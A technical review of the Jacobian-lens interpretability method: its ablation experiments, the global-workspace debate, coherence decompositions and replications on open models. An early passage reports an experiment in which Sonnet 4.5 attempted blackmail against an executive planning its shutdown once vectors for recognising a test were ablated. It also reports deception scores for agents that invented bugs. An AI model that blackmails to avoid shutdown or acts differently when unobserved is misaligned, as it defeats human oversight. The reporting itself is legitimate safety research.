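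Nanda warns that errors in the J-lens vectors matter more for interventions than for readouts. Ablating a vector may remove only part of a concept, and steering against it to remove the rest also pushes the activation along any error in the vector.

He is also sceptical of experiments in which the model writes a long answer after the ablation. In one, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant with access to company email, and the emails showed that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated the vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", the share of answers that described the situation as a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

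The researchers conclude that the model's recognition of the test had been preventing some blackmail. Nanda points out that the ablation may simply have stopped the model from writing that it was in a test, a statement that would likely change everything it wrote afterwards. He still expects some real effect, because the model had never attempted blackmail before the ablation, even in answers that didn't mention a test.

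Gurnee and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment, in which they trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task and asked for them. They then tested it without asking for any reflection. In transcripts where an agent had invented a software bug, training lowered the model's dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07. Ablating 176 vectors for words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25, so general damage from the ablation can't easily explain the loss of honesty.

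On a second test, the same kind of ablation also raised the untrained model's deception score, from 0.38 to 0.48. The trained model's score rose more, from 0.05 to 0.23. Nanda finds the training method interesting but doesn't consider it much evidence for the J-lens in particular, since other theories of how models work could have motivated it.

### How J-lens vectors fit the model's weights

If many parts of the model use the J-space, their weights should respond strongly to J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues tested this without changing any outputs. They fed unit-length J-lens vectors into the next layer's feed-forward block and divided the size of its output by the typical size for random directions. This ratio was about 1 in the early layers but rose to roughly 10 in the middle ones. It stayed near 1 for directions that individual neurons in the preceding layer write to.

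The definition of a J-lens vector makes this result more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The averaged Jacobian includes the effect of the next feed-forward block, so directions that this block amplifies tend to influence the J-lens vectors more. A stronger control would multiply random final-layer directions by the transpose of the same averaged Jacobian and measure the gain of the resulting vectors. If word directions still had a higher gain than these vectors, general amplification by the later layers couldn't explain the result.

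Gurnee and colleagues compared J-lens vectors with directions from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to represent activations as combinations of a few directions. Of the autoencoder's directions, those most closely aligned with the J-space had the highest gain, and in some of the earlier middle layers they had a higher gain than the J-lens vectors. The researchers take this as a sign that J-lens vectors only approximate the directions the model uses.

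They also looked for attention heads, the parallel units in an attention block, that carry J-lens vectors from one token position to another. They scored each head on how much it amplified the vectors and on whether its output for a word still resembled that word's vector more than other words' vectors. They then repeated the test on a randomly rotated copy of the vectors, and the best heads for that copy scored much lower than the best 1% had on the original vectors. The rotation preserved all the angles between the vectors, so the difference depends on how the vectors line up with the model's weights and not only on those angles.

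Turning off these heads tests their causal role. At the most affected layers, 67% of the readout's top 25 words stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% after turning off the same number of random heads. The model's top next-token prediction changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. But reports of implanted thoughts fell from 54% to 9%, while turning off random heads didn't reduce them. This is better evidence of a shared route than the gain measurements are, because it links specific heads to the ability to report implanted thoughts.

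### Do the directions form one system?

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace, a proposed system in the brain that makes selected information available to many specialised processes at once. Global workspace theory is a theory of consciousness, but they take no position on whether such a system implies subjective experience. The comparison is relevant to representation geometry because they claim that the J-space works as one shared system, not just a collection of useful word directions.

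Anthropic invited several experts to respond and published their replies in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark but object that the original draft didn't show information entering the workspace in an all-or-nothing way, as it does in the brain. They propose gradually strengthening the model's input and looking for a sudden switch.

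In a version of this test, Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name with a blend of the initial vectors for two countries, using 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. In the early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the model, the activation switched sharply between the two countries.

Dehaene and Naccache acknowledge this result in their final commentary but still say that all-or-nothing entry "remains to be fully demonstrated". The switch also occurred in the activation as a whole and developed only somewhat sooner in the J-space, so it doesn't clearly distinguish the J-space from the rest of the activation.

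About 25 J-lens vectors can be active at once, whereas most estimates of human working memory are around three or four items. Gurnee and colleagues next tested this capacity by giving the model lists of words. When the words were unrelated, the readouts contained only about six of the words read so far, and one or two at any single layer. When the list had 80 words from one category, nearly all of them appeared in the readouts once the model had read the first few, including words it hadn't reached yet.

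Many of the 25 vectors can therefore belong to one topic. This answers the objection about capacity, but it also means that several active words may be part of a single thought.

Dehaene and Naccache also note that the J-space has no neurons of its own. Its directions lie in the same activations that represent everything else, whereas they expect the brain's workspace to rely on specialised cells. They regard this as an implementation detail. They give more weight to the fact that activity in the brain's workspace can sustain itself through feedback loops, which a transformer lacks within a single pass through its layers. Gurnee and colleagues reply that successive layers can substitute for a limited number of loops. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that the rest of the model consists of separate specialised modules, which the original theory assumes.

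*Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory* reports a more basic objection from the writer and neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who argues that the tests mostly cover properties that naturally come with the ability to report something. This is a fair criticism of the naming task. It is less convincing for the Spanish passages, where the model could report the language but didn't rely on the reportable representation of it to continue the text.

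Nanda's view is more modest than the full workspace comparison. He expects a model to use one consistent direction for a concept when many of its parts read and write that concept, much as programmers agree on a shared interface. A part that receives a concept from only one other part could use a private direction. On this view, J-lens vectors are a useful approximation to the shared directions, but other methods could find them too, and some concepts would be missing. The causal results fit this view better than they fit a single complete system, because number words swapped poorly and the remainder could change some answers.

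### Independent tests on open models

Nanda and two colleagues reproduced several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B with a lens averaged over only 25 passages. Their new finding was that single Chinese tokens in Qwen's vocabulary for phrases such as "what does it mean" appeared in the readout after ambiguous sentences, crossword clues and unexpected line breaks in poetry.

Steering away from these tokens made the model worse at identifying what kind of text it was reading, and the drop was larger than in the comparison condition. This suggests that J-lens vectors can represent a step the model is about to take as well as the concepts it is working with. The team calls the result preliminary because steering can also impair a model in ways unrelated to a vector's meaning.

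*Small models have a global workspace*, an informal post, reports that editing the content of the lens also changed the final answers of some small models. The clearest example was a 1.7-billion-parameter model with no training after pretraining. Whether the edits worked seemed to depend more on how recent the model's pretraining methods were than on its size. But none of the models could report what was in its own J-space, even when editing that content changed its answer.

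In Claude, the same directions support both using a concept in reasoning and reporting it. But results from the small models suggest that a model can use a concept in reasoning without being able to report it. If this holds up, reasoning with a concept and reporting it are separate abilities.

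## Working out what the average keeps and what it loses

Averaging can hide a connection that is strong at every input. The Jacobian of f(x, y) = (x + y², y) has rows (1, 2y) and (0, 1). Its top-right entry, which gives the effect of y on the first output, is 2 at y = 1 and −2 at y = −1. The average of the two matrices has a 0 there, so someone with only the average would find no connection between y and the first output.

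The zero is the correct expected change in the first output after a small rise in y if we don't know which of the two inputs we have. But it doesn't describe how the output changes for either input. The Jacobian lens uses the same kind of average over a thousand passages of text.

### An average can differ from all its members

Suppose a Jacobian stretches one direction by 9 and a perpendicular one by 1, and in another context the two factors are swapped. Each Jacobian has one dominant direction, but their average has none because it stretches both directions by 5. Ostrow and colleagues prove a more general result. If matrices have the same directions and the same singular values, but the pairing of values with directions is random in each matrix, then the singular values of the average all converge to a single number as more matrices are averaged.

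They then looked for this kind of distortion in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B. For each model, they computed 768 Jacobians on texts ranging from Swahili Wikipedia to recipes and SQL queries. Each Jacobian described how an activation halfway through the model affected the activation at the end of the model for the next position. In plots of the top 100 singular values, the mean Jacobian differed visibly from the individual ones, and its leading singular vectors differed too.

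The mismatch may be smaller for the Jacobian lens because it also includes each activation's effect on its own position. The Jacobians for that effect all contain the identity matrix, which averaging can't cancel. The plots also don't show how much of the response to any particular direction the average loses.

### Magnitude, lag coherence and context coherence

Ostrow and colleagues measure that loss by splitting the averaged Jacobian's response to a direction into three factors. In each context, a small step along a unit direction v at one position changes the final activation at every later position. The lag is the number of positions in between.

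- **Magnitude** is the average length of the response over all contexts and lags.
- **Lag coherence** measures agreement between lags. Average the responses over lags within each context, take the average length of the results, and divide by the magnitude.
- **Context coherence** measures agreement between contexts. Take the length of the average over all contexts and lags, and divide it by the average length from the previous step.

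Each denominator is the previous numerator, so when we multiply the factors, everything cancels except the length of the averaged Jacobian's response:

‖Jv‖ = magnitude × lag coherence × context coherence

If the response is (1, 0) in one context and (0, 1) in another, the average is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71. Both responses have length 1, so the context coherence is 0.71. Opposite responses, such as (1, 0) and (−1, 0), give a coherence of 0. For f, a step in y produces (2, 1) at y = 1 and (−2, 1) at y = −1. Each response has length 2.24 and their average, (0, 1), has length 1, so the context coherence is 0.45.

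A slightly larger example has two contexts and two lags.

| Response to v | Next token | Token after that | Average over lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context A | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Context B | (0, 4) | (0, −4) | (0, 0) |

Every response has a length of 4, so the magnitude is 4. The averages over lags have lengths of 4 and 0, or 2 on average, which gives a lag coherence of 0.5. The overall average is (2, 0), whose length is also 2, so the context coherence is 1.

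The context coherence is perfect even though the two contexts respond in perpendicular directions, because context B's responses cancel each other before we compare the contexts. Averaging over contexts first gives (2, 2) and (2, −2), and both coherences come out at 0.71. Their product is 0.5 in either order. Ostrow and colleagues note that the split depends on the order of averaging, so a single coherence value means little unless the order is stated.

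The averaged Jacobian's top singular value is the largest product of magnitude and combined coherence for any unit direction. Each later singular value is the largest product among directions perpendicular to the earlier singular directions. A large singular value alone doesn't establish that contexts agree, because a direction with a magnitude of 10 and a combined coherence of 0.1 gets the same weight as one with a magnitude of 1 and perfect coherence.

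Ostrow and colleagues relate magnitude to finite-time Lyapunov exponents, which describe how quickly a small disturbance grows in a changing system. If a disturbance grows eightfold over 32 layers, its exponent is ln(8)/32, or about 0.065, which means it grows about 6.7% per layer. On this view, the directions that remain after averaging are those along which disturbances grow, or at least persist, in the same way almost everywhere.

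They also derive a bound for their illustrative model, in which each Jacobian has a shared part and a context-specific part. After averaging, the context-specific part can stretch a vector by at most √η times as much as the shared part does, where η is the overlap between the context-specific responses in different contexts. If η is 0.01, this limit is a tenth. The bound assumes that the context-specific responses are, on average, no stronger than the shared ones, which would have to be tested in a language model.

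Some of the context-specific part also remains in the average when the sample is finite. If a direction produces responses of equal length that point in independent random directions across contexts, their average over N contexts still has about 1/√N of that length, or about 3% for a thousand contexts.

### Why a direction can matter without holding much variance

Variance measures how far activations usually move along a direction, while a Jacobian describes the effect of moving them. Ostrow and colleagues use an example with two perpendicular directions to show that the averaged Jacobian puts no limit on the variance of activations along the directions it selects.

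The two directions produce equally strong responses. The response to the first is always the same, but the response to the second changes sign between contexts and from one token to the next, so only the first survives averaging. If activations have a variance of 0.01 along the first direction and 1 along the second, the first holds about 1% of the variance. Swapping the two variances raises its share to about 99% without changing any Jacobian.

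This is why the J-space can have large effects on a model's output while accounting for less than 10% of the variance in its activations. That low share is consistent with Ostrow and colleagues' theory, as they say, but a share of 90% would have been equally consistent, so it doesn't make the theory more likely. It does remove a reason to distrust the causal experiments.

They also use lag coherence to explain why the lens finds a concept that Claude has been told to concentrate on during another task, arguing that such a concept would be present at all positions. But lag coherence measures something slightly different, which is whether a change at one position has the same effect on several later outputs. A concept could be present everywhere and still affect each word differently.

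### Predictions in a small artificial task

The formula for the three factors is true by definition, so experiments can test only the prediction that a trained network's directions will appear in the lens in the order the factors imply.

Ostrow and colleagues tested this with a hidden Markov model, a process whose visible tokens depend on hidden states that change at random. Theirs had three hidden states, each moving around its own ring of positions. About one token in five showed all three positions and the rest were blank, so a model had to store the last positions shown and estimate where the states had moved since. For this task, the researchers could calculate the best possible predictor, called a Bayes filter, and its Jacobians.

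In each test, the three states differed mainly in one factor.

| Factor varied | How the three states differed | Predicted values |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | Chance of avoiding a random reset at each step: 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.82, 1.23, 1.50 |
| Lag coherence | Movement per step: none, a quarter turn, a half turn | 1, 0.35, 0.24 |
| Context coherence | How often the token shows the opposite position: never, 12.5%, 50% | 1, 0.75, 0 |

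A state that makes a half turn at every step is on opposite sides of its ring at successive tokens. Knowing its current position therefore changes successive predictions in opposite ways, and most of the effect cancels when averaged over lags. In the context test, a visible key determines whether the next token shows a state's true position or the opposite one. If the key reverses the position shown half the time, the same token is evidence for opposite true positions equally often, and the effect cancels when averaged over contexts.

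The researchers trained two-layer transformers with 128-dimensional activations, using eight random seeds per test. The networks predicted almost as well as the Bayes filter. In the magnitude test, the lens ranked the three states in the predicted order for every seed. In the lag test, it did so for every seed in the initial vectors and for seven of the eight after the first layer. This is strong agreement, since a random ranking of three states would be correct only one time in six.

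The context test also gave the predicted order, but with more noise. The coherence of the state with a predicted value of 0 was much higher than in the Bayes filter, and that of the other two was lower. Several lens directions matched other information, such as the key itself or whether the token was blank.

Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may be biased towards processing information the same way in every context. A simpler possibility after the first layer is that the network has already used the key to correct the displayed position, leaving later computation with a value that means the same thing in every context. This wouldn't explain the high coherence in the initial vectors.

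A harder test was predicting where two states would trade places in the ranking. One state stood still and the other rotated, and the researchers varied the first one's persistence probability. Their formula gave the crossing point almost exactly for the Bayes filter. In 220 trained transformers, the average crossing was off by up to about 0.07 in that probability, in one direction before the first layer and the other after it. The theory is therefore useful for predicting the ranking but less accurate for predicting quantities.

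The researchers also used this task to test the frequency-selective lenses, which multiply the response at lag τ by e^(−iωτ) before averaging, so ω = 0 gives the ordinary lens. As they varied ω, the lens gave the most weight to whichever state was rotating at a matching rate, though they reported this for only one seed.

Changing ω affects only agreement between lags. If contexts disagree, their responses cancel at every frequency. Ostrow and colleagues suggest finding directions on which contexts disagree by minimising context coherence instead. The search would also have to require a large magnitude, since a direction with a tiny, erratic effect has low coherence too.

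All of these tests used toy models on tasks built to separate the three factors, a limitation Ostrow and colleagues acknowledge. Their comparison of singular values used real language models but didn't test whether coherence predicts which concepts the lens finds in them.

### The least-squares account

A rival theory treats the averaged Jacobian as the slope of a best-fitting line. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) start from the linear map that best predicts the average of the present and future final activations from one intermediate activation h. They ask when the averaged Jacobian equals the slope of this map.

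The argument is easiest to follow when h is a single number. Let s(h) be the slope of the logarithm of its probability density. For a smooth density and a function f that doesn't grow too quickly, integration by parts gives

average of f′(h) = −average of f(h)·s(h)

If h is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², then s(h) = −(h − μ)/σ². The right side becomes Cov(f(h), h)/σ², the slope of the least-squares line. This is Stein's lemma, and a matrix version holds for whole activations.

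Ostrow and colleagues object that activations are far from Gaussian. Yan and colleagues already allow for this by deriving the exact gap between the two slopes, which is the average product of the output's deviation from its mean and the difference between s(h) and its Gaussian form. The disagreement is therefore about how large the gap is.

In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that both the non-Gaussian gap and the error from fitting a straight line to a curve were smaller in layers closer to the output. They suggest this explains why the lens fails in early layers. But their formula for the total error wrongly adds a squared output error to the squared size of a difference between slopes, which has different units. The slope difference should first be weighted by how much the activations vary.

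Even if activations were perfectly Gaussian, the argument would have a more basic problem, because it treats the final activation as a function of h alone. The final activation also depends on activations at other positions, which are correlated with h. If h holds an unused copy of the answer, the least-squares slope can be large even though the derivative is 0. The tuned lens and the J-lens differ in the same way. The three-factor account avoids this problem because it describes only the Jacobians, not prediction.

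### Which pairs of positions dominate the average

Yan and colleagues also examined which pairs of positions contribute most to the averaged Jacobian. They defined a pair's energy as the squared size of the Jacobian from an activation at one position to the final activation at the same position or a later one. In each layer, a small proportion of pairs accounted for most of the energy, and the energy was more concentrated in deeper layers.

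When Yan and colleagues plotted roughly the top 13% of pairs in each layer, two patterns stood out. Many pairs lay on or near the diagonal, where an activation affects its own position or the next few, a pattern they call "short horizons". The others formed lines, either because one activation affected many later positions or because many earlier activations affected one later position. They call this pattern "sparse concepts".

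They then rebuilt the lens from selected pairs in 200 texts and tested it on the six types of prompt that Gurnee and colleagues used. For one score, they counted how many consecutive layers, ending with the last, gave the correct next token. For the other, they counted the combinations of layer and position at which a hidden word appeared among the lens's top ten.

| Pairs used to build the lens | Consecutive final layers with correct next token | Places where the hidden word appeared |
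|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 18.7 |
| Top 50% by energy | 0.98 | 18.6 |
| Top 20% | 1.00 | 22.1 |
| Top 10% | 1.00 | 22.0 |
| Top 1% | 0.98 | 16.5 |
| Same position only | 1.00 | 17.1 |
| All except same position | 0.63 | 15.0 |

Keeping the top 20% of pairs raised the hidden-word count by 18%. The gain came mainly from multilingual, arithmetic and typo prompts, while the count for multi-step questions fell slightly. Yan and colleagues expected removing the same-position pairs to leave a lens specialised in hidden words, but it lowered both scores. They describe the work as unfinished.

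The hidden-word count is an imperfect measure because it rises when a lens shows a hidden word in more places but doesn't fall when the lens shows irrelevant words. The researchers also compared the cut-offs on the same prompts they used to report the gain. Still, the result agrees with an earlier finding by Gurnee and colleagues that the mean recovered hidden words slightly better than the median, which is less affected by very large derivatives.

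Yan and colleagues describe the low-energy pairs as noise. But independent noise would largely cancel in an average over so many pairs, so removing it should make little difference. The low-energy pairs may instead share a component unrelated to the hidden word. Energy can't distinguish these two cases, because it measures the size of each Jacobian and not whether the Jacobians share a component.

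*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) adds evidence that cancellation occurs in real models. It measures the average stretch of averaged Jacobians on a scale where the identity matrix scores 1. In Qwen3.6-27B, an averaged Jacobian across 39 layers scored only 0.46. Its output had a cosine similarity of 0.19 with the activation it was meant to predict, and its top word matched the model's in 2% of cases.

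Wang and Reid attribute the small size of the average to disagreement between prompts. Weak individual responses could also produce it, but Yan and colleagues found that individual Jacobians in Qwen3-8B had more energy when they started in earlier layers. If the same is true of the larger model, the individual matrices grow with distance while their average shrinks, which would require cancellation.

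The same averaged Jacobian nevertheless preserved "Italy" on a prompt about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. The word still ranked first in the readout after the 39-layer step. Ouro-2.6B applies the same 48 layers four times. An averaged Jacobian between two of these passes came closer to the target activation, with a cosine of 0.31–0.45, but lost "Italy". This is only one prompt, but it shows that overall accuracy can be a poor guide to whether a particular concept survives averaging.

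### Squaring before averaging

Squaring the Jacobians before averaging them prevents opposite responses from cancelling. To measure how different two images look to people, Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, averaged JᵀJ, the transpose of the Jacobian times the Jacobian, for an image model. For any direction v, vᵀJᵀJv is the squared length of Jv, so the average gives the expected squared response to v.

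For f, a step in y has a squared response of 5 at both y = 1 and y = −1, so the average squared response is also 5. The ordinary average Jacobian gives a response of length 1. Dividing 1² by 5 and taking the square root gives the context coherence of 0.45 from before. Computing both averages for a language model on the same passages would therefore identify directions whose strong effects largely cancel in the Jacobian lens.

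In the image model, this weighting raised the rank correlation with human judgements of distorted pictures from 0.784 to 0.850. A version fitted to a single image had a median overlap of 0.72 with the full version, about the same as the agreement between two different methods on the same image (0.69). So the directions that matter may be largely the same across images. Language models could differ, and the same directions can matter for different inputs but have different effects.

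However, squaring discards the direction of the response. At y = 1 and y = −1, the first output moves in opposite directions, but the squared responses are identical. The squared average can therefore show that a direction matters, but not which words it promotes, so it complements the Jacobian lens but can't replace it.

Cancellation also matters for methods that build on the averaged Jacobian. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) uses the singular values of that Jacobian to divide activations into a "live" space and a "quiet" one before training a sparse autoencoder. A direction that strongly affects later layers in every context, but in opposite ways that cancel in the average, would fall into the quiet space.

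### Regions instead of global directions

Another way to avoid cancellation is to stop looking for one set of directions that applies everywhere. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide activations into as many as 32,000 regions, each with its own centre and ten directions of local variation. An activation x in region k is then approximately

x ≈ μₖ + Wₖz

where μₖ is the centre, the columns of Wₖ are the local directions, and z says how far the activation lies along each one. The method, called a mixture of factor analysers, learns the regions and directions together. Shafran and colleagues fitted it to 100 million activations at each of two layers in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

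One region in Llama contained text about film and fiction genres. Moving an activation towards its centre promoted words such as "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom". The local directions separated fantasy from television and detective stories. Broader concepts, such as emotions, could occupy several neighbouring regions. When a language model judged 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% shared one with all three. These figures would be easier to interpret alongside the rate for randomly chosen regions.

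Shafran and colleagues tested whether the regions identified information the model uses. When the task was to change the continent Gemma associates with a place, the method scored 85.7%, compared with 71.7% for a sparse autoencoder and 84.2% for the best supervised method. Using only the centres worked just as well. But on a multiple-choice task, where the model must track the position of the correct answer, dropping the local directions reduced accuracy from 80% to 39%.

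In most settings, moving activations towards a region's centre also steered the models better than using sparse autoencoder directions, with about double the median score in Gemma. Prompting the model worked better than either method. The results support the view that local structure is a useful way to describe activations, though a global description could also work well for some concepts.

Shafran and colleagues model where activations lie, not how later layers respond to them. Averaging Jacobians within each region could combine the two approaches. For f, one region around y = 1 and another around y = −1 would keep the entries of 2 and −2 separate. However, this would need much more data. A thousand passages of 128 tokens provide 128,000 activations per layer, which is only 16 for each of 8,000 regions.

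Even an average over one region of activation space could hide differences between the Jacobians in it, because a Jacobian depends on the rest of the text as well as on the activation at one position. Two nearly identical activations could have opposite effects if an instruction elsewhere in the prompt changes how later layers use them.

### What the lens favours and what it can miss

By construction, the Jacobian lens gives the most weight to directions whose effects are large, last for many tokens and are similar across the sampled texts. A topic the model may mention at any point in the next few sentences fits this description well. The readout then gives extra weight to effects that match single words in the vocabulary.

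An important direction can fail to meet these conditions in several ways. Its effect may depend on something elsewhere in the context, such as a negation. Its effect may also change from word to word, as grammatical information probably does, or the direction may matter only in unusual texts. For example, if a direction produces a response of 10 in one context out of a hundred and none in the rest, its average response is 0.1. Its context coherence is 1, because the zero responses don't cancel the nonzero one, but its magnitude is small.

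Curved representations can also cause cancellation. If a model arranges the days of the week in a circle, a step in one fixed direction moves the day forward on one side of the circle and backward on the other. These shifts nearly cancel when averaged over all seven days, even if the model uses the circle to work out dates.

This complicates the claim that the J-space supports flexible reasoning while automatic processing happens elsewhere. Sonnet 4.5 wrapped lines at the right width without any numbers appearing in the readout, which Gurnee and colleagues rightly take as evidence of processing outside the J-space. But however the model organised its reasoning, the averaged Jacobian would give little weight to a running count that affects only whether the next token is a line break, because that effect is brief and depends on the required width.

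The interventions with J-lens vectors still show that those directions affect reasoning and report. To show that they are privileged, researchers would also need to test directions with equally large individual responses but low coherence. If changing the low-coherence directions disrupted reasoning just as much, the J-space would be the part of the model's reasoning that remains after averaging, not a separate system.

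## Checking the result on inputs and step sizes outside the sample

An averaged Jacobian predicts the effects of small changes to an activation, based on the texts included in the average. Researchers then apply it to other texts and make larger changes, so they need to check whether another sample of the same kind of text would give the same matrix, whether a different kind of text would, and whether the predictions still hold for large changes.

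An average that is stable across samples from one corpus may not hold for other inputs or larger steps. Suppose a small step along some direction raises a word's score by 3 in ordinary prose and by 1 in computer code. Large samples from a corpus of 90% prose and 10% code will consistently give an average of about 2.8, while large samples from a corpus of code will give about 1. Neither average measures the effect of a step ten times as long.

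### Convergence on one corpus

Gurnee and colleagues built lenses for Claude Sonnet 4.5 using 1 to 1,000 passages. They scored each lens on how highly it ranked hidden words and on how much the model's output changed when they ablated its vectors. Ten passages were enough to beat the logit lens and the tuned lens, and adding more helped only modestly.

This helps anyone who wants to build a lens with little compute, but the ranking of words can stabilize before the matrix does. If the hidden word scores 5 and the runner-up scores 3, both scores can be off by almost 1 without changing the order.

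A more direct check is to compute the matrix twice from separate passages and compare the results. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a page on Hugging Face, reports a similarity of 0.987 between two samples of 25 prompts each. If this is a cosine similarity, and each estimate is the true average plus an independent random error, the error is about 11% of the average's size. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, a thousand prompts would reduce it to about 2%.

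That calculation assumes that no single passage dominates the average. If one passage in a thousand has a Jacobian 500 times the usual size and pointing the same way as the rest, it contributes about a third of the average, and a sample without it will give a noticeably different matrix. Because some Jacobians were extremely large, Gurnee and colleagues also considered discarding passages with outlying Jacobians and positions with outlying activations.

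Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is another way to compare two samples. The analyst centers each sample's word vectors, tabulates the inner product of every pair, and takes the cosine between the two tables. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* reports a median CKA of 0.997 between lenses built from two sets of 125 Wikipedia passages. Elie Bakouch, in *J-space, open models*, reports about the same figure for two independent fits of one model.

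CKA ignores rotations, which is useful for comparing different models because their coordinates don't have to match. But two samples from the same model share their coordinates, so a rotation between them would be a real disagreement. Suppose the vectors for "cat" and "dog" are (1, 0) and (0, 1) in one half of the sample, and (0, 1) and (−1, 0) in the other. CKA is 1, but the cosine between the two vectors for each word is 0, which reveals the disagreement.

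Two estimates of a matrix can also agree closely overall but have large relative errors in the weaker directions. Suppose the true average has singular values of 100 and 1, and sampling adds an error of about 1 to each of the matrix's four entries. The expected cosine between two such estimates is about 0.9996, but the weaker direction's singular value is no larger than the error. Anyone who plans to steer along a particular direction should therefore check the agreement for that direction.

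### Changing the corpus

Gurnee and colleagues tried restricting the distribution of texts and changing which positions counted towards the average. For example, they left out the first few tokens of each passage, or positions where the next token wasn't a letter or number. None of these changes improved the lens much, but the matrices may still have differed, since two different matrices can work equally well for finding hidden words.

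There is better evidence that a lens can be useful outside the corpus it was fitted to. Gurnee and colleagues fitted their J-lens to text resembling pretraining data, then used it on conversations, a face drawn in keyboard characters and the raw amino-acid sequence of a fluorescent protein. On the face and the protein, it gave coherent intermediate words where the logit lens gave mostly noise. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the method, so the examples don't show how often it transfers this well. A lens fitted to protein sequences might still have quite different vectors.

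In one of six experiments, Bakouch studied how the averaged Jacobian depends on the corpus in open models, and warns that changing the text changes the average. An AI agent helped plan the experiments, ran them "autonomously (almost)" by Bakouch's account, and wrote most of the article. Bakouch also disclaims expertise in the field. The warning follows from the definition of an average, but the measurements need independent replication before anyone relies on them.

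Another of these experiments concerns text length. The agent measured how strongly a small change at one position affects the output a given number of tokens later. In a 128-token passage, only about the first 30 positions have a token 96 places after them, and those positions may not be typical.

In a middle layer of a Qwen model, the effect after 96 tokens was 56% of the effect after 12 tokens when measured on short passages, but 26% on texts of 4,096 tokens. Much of the apparent persistence therefore came from using short passages. The order of the layers stayed the same, with effects from early layers fading most slowly and those from the last layers fastest.

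The agent recombined the measurements from long texts into ordinary lenses, which correlated with the standard lenses at 0.996 and 0.987 in the two models tested. Comparing whole lenses would not, therefore, have revealed the error about persistence. The lens that Gurnee and colleagues used for Claude also comes from 128-token passages, so it does not directly measure effects over longer distances.

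Every Jacobian through the residual stream includes the identity matrix, which can make lenses from different corpora look more similar than they are. Suppose the identity contributes (1, 0, 0) to two responses, and the layers add (0, 1, 0) to one and (0, 0, 1) to the other. The additions are perpendicular, but the full responses, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), have a cosine of 0.5. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* reports that a randomly initialised model scored 0.509 against the fully trained one, but only 0.008 after the identity's contribution was subtracted.

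### One layer's Jacobian on different prompts

In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) asked whether Jacobians agree across prompts because they wanted to use them to steer models. Their controller predicts how a change at one layer will affect later layers. Recomputing every layer's Jacobian for each new word would be slow, so they computed it once, at the average activation for a set of example prompts, and reused it. Each Jacobian covers one layer and only the last token position.

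To compare two Jacobians W and X, they took the top m output directions of each and multiplied each direction by its singular value. With these as the columns of B_W and B_X, the score is

similarity = ‖B_Wᵀ B_X‖∗ / (‖B_W‖ · ‖B_X‖)

where ‖·‖∗ is the sum of a matrix's singular values and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score is 1 if both Jacobians have the same output directions with proportional strengths, and 0 if the directions are all perpendicular. If the two share a pair of directions, but with strengths of 3 and 1 in one and 1 and 3 in the other, the score is 0.6.

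Skifstad and colleagues compared 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B. For prompts on different concepts, similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was lower in between. For prompts all about clouds, similarity was more consistent across layers, at around 0.5 in the intermediate ones. They found the same general pattern in Qwen-2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3-8B.

They also compared prompts from different kinds of text, such as code and Japanese. Agreement was stronger within each kind than between kinds, but didn't disappear between them. This supports the idea that a layer responds in partly the same way across very different inputs. But agreement is weakest in the intermediate layers, which is less encouraging for the Jacobian lens because the lens is most informative there. A lens also spans many layers, and differences at each could add up.

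The score compares only output directions, so a Jacobian that responds to "France" and one that responds to "China" could score 1 if they produced the same output. It also ignores signs, so a Jacobian and its negative score 1 even though their average is zero. A score of 0.8 can therefore accompany low context coherence, and it doesn't mean that one matrix can replace the other with 80% accuracy.

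### A loose bound and stable tracking

Skifstad and colleagues then asked how far the model could drift from a planned path if the controller relied on fixed Jacobians. Let δₖ be the difference between the actual activation at layer k and the reference activation on that path. At the next layer, this difference becomes

δₖ₊₁ = (Aₖ − Kₖ)δₖ + rₖ − εₖ

Here Aₖ is the layer's Jacobian at the reference activation, and Kₖδₖ is the correction that the controller subtracts. The term rₖ is the error of the first-order prediction. The term εₖ is needed because the reference path is an average over prompts, and running a layer on an average activation doesn't generally give the average of its outputs. (The average of 1² and 3² is 5, but the square of their average is 4.)

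If the prediction error is never more than ½Lₖ‖δₖ‖², where Lₖ measures how curved the layer's response is, then

‖δₖ‖ ≤ ‖Φₖ,₁‖·‖δ₁‖ + Σ ‖Φₖ,ᵢ₊₁‖·(‖εᵢ‖ + ½Lᵢ‖δᵢ‖²), summed over i from 1 to k − 1

The matrix Φₖ,ᵢ is the product of the matrices A − K from layer i up to layer k. It determines how much of a deviation at layer i remains at layer k. The bound sums what could remain of the initial deviation and of each layer's errors. It gets smaller with depth if the controller shrinks deviations faster than new errors arise.

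Nobody knows the true value of Lᵢ for a language model, so Skifstad and colleagues estimated it by running the controller on random prompts, computing 2‖rᵢ‖/‖δᵢ‖² from the observed errors, and taking the largest value at each layer. The resulting bound held at every layer in ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B. But other prompts could produce larger values, so the bound isn't guaranteed to hold for every prompt.

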